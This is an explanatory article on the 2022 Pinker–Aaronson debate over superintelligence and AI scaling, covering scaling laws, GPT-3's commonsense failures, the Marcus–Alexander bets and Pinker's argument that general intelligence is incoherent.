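# The 2022 debate between Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson on superintelligence and AI scaling

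## Pinker, Aaronson and the meaning of scaling in 2022

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether a machine could ever be "superintelligent", and whether making existing AI models larger was a way to get there, in two posts on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, on 27 June and 21 July 2022. Pinker held that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular goals and surroundings, and not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Aaronson held that a machine far beyond any human thinker is conceivable and consistent with the laws of physics. He saw whether anyone could build one as an engineering question, and did not claim to know the answer.

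The debate grew out of an email discussion that Aaronson (2022) describes in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. The other participants were Pinker; the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had been collecting the mistakes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3; Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. By Aaronson's account, he and Alexander were struck more by GPT-3's abilities, and the others more by its blunders. Hofstadter, however, also said that the future power of such systems terrified him. Pinker eventually wrote an essay setting out his view and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would publish it. Aaronson published the essay, his reply and Pinker's response in one post, and kept arguing in the comments.

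The second post, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), started from a question by Sarah Constantin, an earlier guest writer on the blog, about g, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests. By then, Aaronson could identify a main point of disagreement, which was whether any coherent concept of superintelligence exists. Aaronson answered with a qualified yes, and Pinker with a strong no.

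Pinker, a professor at Harvard, is known for his work on language and on the mind as a set of specialised parts. In New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a participant in the July discussion traced his outlook to his research on regular and irregular verbs. Pinker argues that English speakers produce "walked" with a rule but retrieve "went" from memory, so forming the past tense looks like one skill but relies on two mechanisms. Someone who has studied such cases for years will want to know what makes up "intelligence" before agreeing that there could be more of it.

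Aaronson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Ten days before the first post, Aaronson (2022) told his readers in *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave, starting the following week, to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI, the company whose model was in dispute. He later described himself as on leave "for a couple of years" in an interview with The Texas Orator (2024). He had long been sceptical that superintelligent AI was near, but he wrote that GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had made worrying about it seem prudent to him.

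### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that performs at or above human level across very many tasks and settings. Views differ considerably on what qualifies. On the day of the first exchange, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) listed four uses of the term in his post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. The weakest requires only top marks on tests such as the SAT and the ability to pass as human in conversation. The second requires a system that could replace an above-average worker in many industries, and the third requires AI that has actually changed the work of a large fraction of people. The strongest includes consciousness, malice and superintelligence.

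A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but in July he described it as a machine as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person.

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is computation. If it is true, a suitable computer with the right program could in principle do whatever a brain does. Aaronson's argument relied on this view, which he assumed Pinker shared. In his June reply, Pinker disputed other steps in the argument but not this one.

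"Scaling", finally, meant in 2022 the practice of improving a model by giving it more parameters, more training data and more computation. (Since 2024 people also use the word for computation spent on reinforcement learning and on each answer.)

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network takes in up to 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 English words, passes them through 96 layers of arithmetic and calculates a probability for each possible next token. To write a passage, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation, with no separate step to check whether the result is true.

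The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside those layers. During training, the program runs the network on real text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did this over 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and the English Wikipedia. Their full model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design.

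The new part was how Brown and colleagues used the trained model. Researchers usually got a language model to do a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is its French translation. They typically gave between 10 and 100 examples and called the method "few-shot" learning.

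One of their tests, LAMBADA, involves predicting the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole paragraph. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with a set of examples in fill-in-the-blank form. Examples in the same form lowered the score of the smallest model in the series, which had 125 million parameters, by almost 20%. On this test, the ability to pick up a task from examples came with size, without anyone programming it in. GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where it scored 29.9% with examples, compared with 44.5% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up.

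### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many training runs. The usual measure of error is the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, then average over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

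Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Where data were plentiful and training ran long enough, they found that the loss L fell with the number of parameters N like this:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, whose exact value depends on how one splits text into tokens, and N excludes the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position. The constant cancels when one compares two model sizes. Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling them cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

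The formula gives a loss of 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. This means that the average probability (geometric mean) the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 6% to about 10%.

These gains from a tenfold increase were modest but very regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end of their range. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the matching trend for computation by another two orders of magnitude and found only small departures from it. A company could thus estimate roughly how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

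The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it predicts that the loss approaches zero as models grow, whereas real text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten at some point, and later versions of the formula add a constant below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a treatment of deep learning theory, presents such laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between regimes.

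There is a larger gap between the formula and what the email group was arguing about, because a lower loss does not guarantee a particular new ability. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and correct sums, for example, are a tiny part of that text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models (2022)* compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Its examples include GPT-3's arithmetic, which improved abruptly somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, at a point that varied with the operation and the number of digits. Two years later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report) (2024)* said it was still unclear whether anyone could reliably predict, far in advance, if and when a specific capability would appear, though a different measure of progress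 may make some capabilities easier to foresee. So nobody in June 2022 could work out from Kaplan's formula whether a larger GPT would stop making the mistakes that Marcus and Davis had found.

### What a larger model would cost

Barak commented under the first post that almost any graph of ability against model size has a logarithmic size axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the size. A straight line on such a graph means that a model ten times bigger is somewhat better, but not nearly ten times better. In his own post, Barak discussed BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks with scores that mostly run from 0 to 100. For one group of tasks, he read off a gain of about four points for every tenfold increase in size, although the scores of Google's PaLM, then among the largest models, were rising faster. He advised that a laboratory that builds a virtual sixth-grader should expect a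 virtual seventh-grader the following year, rather than the Einstein others were expecting.

The other point concerned money and depended on a result only a few months old. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed both GPT-3 and Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computation.

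Barak's cost figure follows from that equal proportion. The computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the number of training tokens does too, total computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train. Under Kaplan's older advice, the multiple would have been closer to 550.

He then worked out training costs in dollars. Estimates for GPT-3 ran from $5 million to $20 million, and he used the lowest. That gave him about $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion, at 2022 prices and on 2022 hardware. He thought scaling might well produce, somewhere in that range, a system that could do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He also supposed that a system that cost more than $100 billion to train might never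 get built.

These calculations were very rough, as Barak said. He rounded GPT-3 down to 100 billion parameters; using the true figure of 175 billion lowers the estimated cost of the 10-trillion-parameter model from $50 billion to about $16 billion. But GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla. Training a model of GPT-3's size at Chinchilla's ratio would have cost nearly twelve times what GPT-3 did. With both corrections, the estimate is around $190 billion.

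Barak worried about reliability as well as price. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time looks excellent on a test of single questions, but it would complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time if it had the same chance of error at each step. He expected that generally useful AI was achievable and would take new ideas as well as scale. In the comment thread, he placed himself somewhere between Pinker and Aaronson.

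## The quarrel over GPT-3's blunders, 2020 to 2022

Pinker's essay opened by asking whether larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that Marcus and Davis had been drawing out of GPT-3 and publishing since 2020. The argument over these mistakes intensified in early June 2022, when Alexander tried some of the prompts that had produced them on a newer version of the model.

### The tests of August 2020

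In the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) presented six short stories that GPT-3 had continued badly. Each prompt described an everyday situation and broke off where common sense suggests what should come next. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them.

In one story, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, you want to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3 had you remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. A table saw is built into a workbench, so it could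 not cut a door that is still standing.

The full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), lists 157 tests. Most are pairs in which Summers-Stay ran the same prompt twice, once with GPT-3 always giving the continuation it rated most probable and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed, but warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled sensibly without keeping count. The 45% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use, though the collection does show that such mistakes existed and were easy to find.

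When the extra ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as correct, but when it was grape juice, the drinker died. The build-up of the story seems to have mattered more than what was in the glass. Marcus and Davis gave roughly this explanation, saying that a phrase like "You are now dead" often follows such a passage in ordinary text. They concluded that GPT-3 learned how words relate to other words and nothing about the things they refer to. In the terms of the later debate, they were claiming that it had no world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change.

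Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reply that a better prompt would get a better answer, and they tried one. When they recast the juice story in a longer prompt as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist could say that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and the story had obscured it. Marcus and Davis answered that the model was unreliable because nobody could tell in advance which wording would produce the right answer.

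### Alexander's reruns

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, tested the latest version of GPT-3 on fifteen prompts. Nine were prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020 as failures of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, and the other six were those from the Technology Review article. For one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 had given a total of 24, and the new model gave four. Its other answers included taking the legs off the dining table and having the thirsty drinker take a sip to find out whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice.

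By his count, the new model got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly one graded. Of the six GPT-3 failures, it got four clearly right. He gave half a point for a fifth, about a defence lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit. The new model's answer still had the lawyer wear it to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate and suggested some excuses.

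Alexander also defended some of the wrong answers. Marcus had expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to end in "English", but the model wrote "Spanish". Alexander argued that people seldom announce in English that they are fluent in English, so someone who mentions a language probably means another one. When he asked the model for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, it answered English.

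Alexander expected the pattern to repeat with image generators. Marcus would publish a list of things a model could not do, a larger model would do most of them a year or two later, and Marcus would find new ones. Alexander added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about intelligence, since someone could improve ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, so that it no longer said "Hello" in the middle of a conversation, and it would still understand nothing.

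Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning almost the whole 2020 collection, trying each prompt once. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they found much less improvement than Alexander had.

| Verdict | August 2020, 157 tests | June 2022, 80 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Clearly wrong | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

They pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Some answers had become worse. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that seven frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

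This is a serious problem for a sample of six. Suppose a model gets each prompt right half the time, by chance. If someone retests six prompts that it failed, it will get at least four right about a third of the time, even though the model has not changed. Real models are less random than that, and Davis and Marcus found the 2022 version less variable than the old one. Still, Alexander's four out of six is weak evidence by itself.

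The rerun of the full set also has a weakness in its marking. Davis and Marcus marked strictly, and one bad detail was enough to fail an answer. In one story a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup. GPT-3 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but added that you could ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons, and they failed the answer because of the fork. They agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject, but their three-grade scale hides much of that change.

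Neither rerun isolates the effect of size, because the newer model was also trained differently. Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and he was unsure whether it was better than the original at all.

### Patched answers and fresh mistakes

Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he denied that this showed much about understanding. One reason was that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added the published examples to it. Others had the same suspicion. In March 2022, *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?*, a post on a statistics blog, described asking GPT-3 again about a meaningless correlation that it had earlier tried to explain. GPT-3 now gave the same sensible reply every time,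 that there was no known reason for the correlation.

Alexander had anticipated this. He checked each of Marcus's prompts against a similar one of his own and found no sign that anyone had patched the model for Marcus's exact wording. This makes word-for-word patching unlikely, but it cannot exclude training on many problems of the same type. It is debatable whether such training would count as cheating, since people also learn by practicing on many similar problems.

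Marcus's other reason was that new failures were easy to find. That month many people were excited that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. By Marcus's account, Davis got a wrong answer with this method on his first attempt, when he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's output stated that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and it gave nine months as the answer. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) posted more examples, which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He had left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right.

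Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

Marcus and Alexander agreed about what would happen next but disagreed about what it meant. Marcus's inference from GPT-3's blunders to a missing world model assumes that anything with a world model would avoid such blunders. Alexander doubted this. He asked one five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3. She got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%, and he did not think she lacked a world model. He added that people make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating. He thought that enough pattern-matching becomes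 a world model, without the need for a separate part.

Marcus's argument also requires the defect to persist in larger models, and a failure at one size is poor evidence about a size that nobody has tried. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion parameters, about 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, and called this the "irresponsible" answer. If that was right, nobody had yet tested a model of the relevant size. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus (2022) replied that he had never claimed proof. He argued that few projects in history had received so much money, and that persistent weaknesses in such a well-funded effort were a reason to consider alternatives.

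Alexander's inference has a different gap, because it assumes that the mistakes that were fixed are typical of the rest. The mistakes Marcus had published were disappearing, but a published list can only shrink, whatever happens to the mistakes nobody has written down. The most useful measurement would have been how many new prompts a determined critic has to write before each model fails. Marcus partly conceded that this number would rise, since he thought GPT-4 might make fewer blunders per attempt. But he and Davis had kept no record of the prompts they discarded in 2020, so there was no baseline for comparison.

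### Emergent abilities

Alexander also argued for scaling on the grounds that GPT-3 had suddenly acquired abilities GPT-2 lacked, such as three-digit arithmetic, without anyone planning it. A commenter under Aaronson's first post similarly wrote of "emergent features" that appear as models receive more data and computing power. If abilities appear this way, a model's failures are a poor guide to what one ten times larger will do.

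*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the standard statement of the idea, came out in the same month. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected examples from several families of models. Scores typically stayed near the level of random guessing as models grew, then rose steeply past a certain size.

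Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Let p rise in equal steps:

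| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but someone who looks only at the right-hand column sees almost no change for two steps and then a leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit based on how many tokens were wrong, the sharp jump became a fairly smooth rise. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, the smaller models scored slightly above zero. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one for multiple-choice questions.

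The objection explains away the sudden jump but not the improvement itself, so it doesn't help either side much. Alexander loses some of the surprise but gains a steadier trend to extrapolate. The all-or-nothing score is also still valid, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a person who needs the answer cares whether all of it is right.

Later studies suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, even when they used a continuous score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are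 also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one. A forecast of the loss does not provide those probabilities.

### The odds they gave

Alexander ended his second post with five predictions and a probability for each. Marcus went through them one by one.

| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
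| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | No figure; wording too vague |
| The first widely accepted AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | No figure; "descendant" too loose |
| The same, with no shift to deliberately added symbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

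The last two figures for Marcus come from subtracting his own from 100%. He thought it 90% likely that AI needs a paradigm shift and 80% likely that it needs symbol manipulation. By symbol manipulation he meant storing, retrieving and comparing explicit propositions, as older AI systems did. He would count it as a paradigm shift if a language model were used as one component of a larger system with a memory for such propositions. He accepted the last two predictions as bets, though neither man named a stake.

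In his reply to Pinker, Aaronson called these bets on what would be possible by 2030 and remarked that the two men's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. Only the first two bets have that deadline. The other three have no fixed date and depend on a machine that most people agree is AGI. Aaronson's remark fits the last bet best, since Alexander himself put the chance that AGI would require a further paradigm shift at 60%. But on symbolic systems the two men were 46 percentage points apart, on opposite sides of 50%.

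Aaronson had also pressed Marcus to name something GPT-3 did badly that "GPT-10" would still do badly without new ideas. Marcus named reading whole novels and watching whole films, then answering subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives and saying when to laugh. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a merely bigger model could do that.

### The bet on pictures

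The bet in the title of Alexander's first post was with a reader called Vitor and concerned image generators. DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought getting this right required an actual world model, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix it.

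They bet $100 on five descriptions, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five descriptions had a picture that was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

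Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), scoring Google's Imagen at three out of five. Because Imagen would not generate people, he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected that the pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge evaluates AI output, had his staff check them, and they accepted only the cat in a top hat. They found the llama's bell unclear. The farmer barely looked like a farmer, hardly seemed to be in a cathedral, and held a basketball that was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

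*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) recounts the rest of the bet. In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a reader who tried Imagen 3 counted four, though Alexander gave what seems to be the same test only three. On the agreed date, GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and Gwern confirmed the win. Alexander admitted that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by luck.

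Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but rejected the conclusion that AI had mastered such combinations. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so they or variations on them could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had reported the same limit in the post announcing his win, after trying an elaborate description of his own.

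But contamination cannot explain all of the progress. Marcus himself found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 in informal tests, in which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) compared ChatGPT's results in July 2025 with those of November 2024, when it could not draw 11 of the descriptions correctly in three tries. The newer results were "very substantially improved", though some failures remained.

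Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In 2022 he had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what these systems could not manage. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut with prehensile toes, who rides a pelican on a bicycle with a police car behind it.

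## June 2022: Pinker's case that general intelligence is meaningless

In the essay that opens Aaronson's first post, Pinker took a side in the dispute over GPT-3's blunders, but little of his argument depended on it. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the mistakes of the one before, because he agreed with Marcus and Davis that a huge training set could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. But even if the mistakes disappeared, he wrote, that would not show that people use language the way GPT does, or that such models were getting closer to general intelligence. He thought the debate had mixed up a question about human minds with one about engineering.

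The question about minds is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether engineers can get to better AI by making such models larger or need to add other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a way of reasoning with propositions. Pinker thought the questions were connected, because a model that can't understand language can't be a good theory of how people understand it, and a model that fails at something people find easy may lack a mechanism that people have. But a thinking machine could match or beat people while working differently, just as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

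He used this distinction to defend Marcus and Davis against the charge of moving the goalposts. He saw their prompts as experiments on a hypothesis about human language. Scientists keep inventing more sensitive tests of such a hypothesis as rival theories appear, rather than settling it with one test fixed in advance. This is a good defence for the study of minds, but a weaker one for engineering, where people want to know whether a machine can do a job, and where a test that both sides accept beforehand stops either side from reinterpreting the result.

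### The child and the machine

Pinker's most striking evidence that people don't work like GPT-3 was how much text it needs. He put this at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children "get pretty good after 3 years".

His figure seems too high, though not by enough to matter. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to around 220 billion words. By Pinker's conversion, nonstop speech amounts to 50 million words a year, so a child who heard speech day and night for three years would hear 150 million words. GPT-3 was trained on well over a thousand times as many.

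A commenter called Michael M objected that counting only words is unfair, because a baby also takes in a great deal through its eyes, ears and skin. This is a reasonable objection to the ratio, but it also supports Pinker's next point, that children need those surroundings and GPT-3 doesn't. He noted that hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television. GPT-3 learned from text alone, without interacting with anyone. Pinker added that a toddler's first sentences are very different from the output of a half-trained GPT.

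Pinker also thought that GPT-3 and people use language for different purposes. GPT-3 extrapolates text, which people are not particularly good at. People mainly use language to express their intentions and recognise those of others, and can do so in a wide range of situations. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to take in or produce intentions. Pinker thought that designing a system to do this would require hard thinking about how to represent intentions, and he complained that this kind of work had gone out of style in AI.

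Another commenter, N0st, replied that "intention" is at least as poorly defined as "intelligence". The criticism is fair, since Pinker was about to reject general intelligence for lack of a proper definition. But Pinker didn't need the point about intentions, because the evidence about data and surroundings is enough to show that children and GPT-3 learn differently. Nobody in the exchange disputed this, and Aaronson's reply listed GPT-3's failure to model the world as people do among the points both sides accepted.

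### The argument against general intelligence

Pinker thought the engineering question of whether larger models would lead to AGI was probably the wrong one to ask, because "general intelligence" has no meaning. He accepted the IQ factor g as a statistical summary of differences between people, but objected to the idea of general intelligence as an ability that AI researchers could build. He found most descriptions of this ability either circular or mystical. Defining AGI as "smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. The mystical descriptions involve a power to solve any problem.

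Barak's standard, that a system could replace an above-average worker in many industries, avoids these faults because an employer could check it without a theory of intelligence. Barak was somewhat encouraged that the same models could complete both ordinary text and computer code.

Pinker then offered a definition of his own and drew a conclusion from it. His argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". To use information is to perform computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Nobody can call a strategy intelligent without specifying the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy may be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, or good under professional rules and bad under college rules.
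2. Goals come from outside. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, so something else, such as an engineer or natural selection, has to build it into the system.
3. No physical system knows all the laws of the world it lives in, down to the last detail.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. So there will be no all-powerful superintelligence and no "wonder algorithm", only "better and better gadgets".

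He also argued on practical grounds that people are an odd thing to copy, because natural selection gave them a jumble of goals, including comfort, status and the well-being of relatives. He suggested building the best possible self-driving car, translator, dishwasher-emptier, babysitter or protein-folding predictor instead, and asked why anyone would care whether the best driver was also good at babysitting.

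The first three steps are fairly uncontroversial, but the fourth could mean two things. It may mean only that people have to judge intelligence separately for each combination of goal and environment, which follows from the definition. But to reach the fifth step, Pinker needs it to mean that each combination requires a separate machine, or at least a separate mechanism, which doesn't follow. A runner's speed depends on the distance and the surface, yet one runner can be faster than another at every distance on every surface.

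The fifth step also rules out more than the argument supports. If no physical system knows everything, then no machine will be all-powerful. But a superintelligence in Aaronson's sense only has to surpass people, who don't know everything either.

Even Pinker's claim that goals come from outside is awkward for his conclusion. Later in the thread, Aaronson described a very similar claim as a central thesis of people who worry about AI risk. They hold that goals and abilities are independent, so an extremely capable machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. If an engineer can give a system a goal from outside, the system must be separate from that goal and might be able to serve a different one. Whether it would serve the new goal equally well depends on how specialised the system is, and Pinker's premises don't settle that.

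### One player, many games

Andrew Gauthier made the most direct objection in the comments under Aaronson's first post. He accepted Pinker's definition but thought that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A strategy that suits professional basketball may fail in a college game, but a basketball player can work out a strategy for either, and can also drive a car, empty a dishwasher and look after a child. Gauthier took the relevant environment to be the whole world, and considered a system generally intelligent if it can reach goals in the wide variety of situations that occur there. He granted that such a system would do better in some areas than in others.

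Pinker could answer that the player's brain has separate machinery for seeing, balancing, predicting what other people will do and so on, and that people call the bundle "general" because it happens to cover most of what people do. Nick Nolan, a commenter who sided with Pinker in July, gave a version of this answer under Aaronson's second post. Citing the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, he listed five basic human abilities: reasoning about objects, agents, small numbers, geometry and social relations. He argued that people slow down, make mistakes and need aids such as writing when they go beyond these.

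This answer keeps Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, but it makes "only gadgets" harder to defend. If five abilities and some writing materials were enough for people to develop physics and medicine, a modest collection of mechanisms can achieve a huge number of goals. Based on Spelke's list, another commenter, Bruce Smith, suggested that a machine with good versions of all five abilities and one useful extra would be a new kind of superintelligence.

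Vanessa Kosoy, a commenter who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, gave three reasons to expect that much of the machinery is shared between goals:

- Almost any goal requires building a model of the world from evidence and working backwards from the goal to a plan. A plan creates smaller goals, each of which needs its own plan, so even a system with a single final goal has to be able to pursue many others.
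- Evolution selected people for things like finding food on the savanna, and they ended up able to land on the moon. That would be very surprising if each goal needed its own kind of intelligence.
- Machine learning systems for very different tasks, from playing Go to translating text, use a fairly small number of the same building blocks. She accepted that each task works best with its own design, but thought the gain from specialising was small compared with the gain from having powerful general components.

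Kosoy's point about evolution is the hardest for Pinker to answer, because it concerns the only minds that everyone agrees are intelligent. Pinker could point out that people reached the moon as a society, with centuries of accumulated knowledge and thousands of specialists, but each specialist had used a brain that evolved for the savanna to learn skills that weren't needed there.

Gauthier also questioned whether gadgets can remain narrow. A robot trained only to empty dishwashers will do well until there is a cat on the counter, a child in front of the machine or a sprinkler going off. To handle these, it would need a broader model of the world that includes cats, children and sprinklers. Pinker's list of desirable gadgets includes a babysitter, which would have to cook, talk, settle arguments and recognise an emergency. A machine that could do all this well would already have to be fairly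 general.

Pinker questioned why anyone would want one machine for everything. In July, Aaronson pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked the same about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. These tasks have very little in common, yet the general-purpose computer does all of them. The parallel is imperfect, because someone had to write a separate program for each task, and Pinker could say that the programs are his gadgets. It does show that having many different uses is no argument against a single machine, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire the equivalent of a new program by itself.

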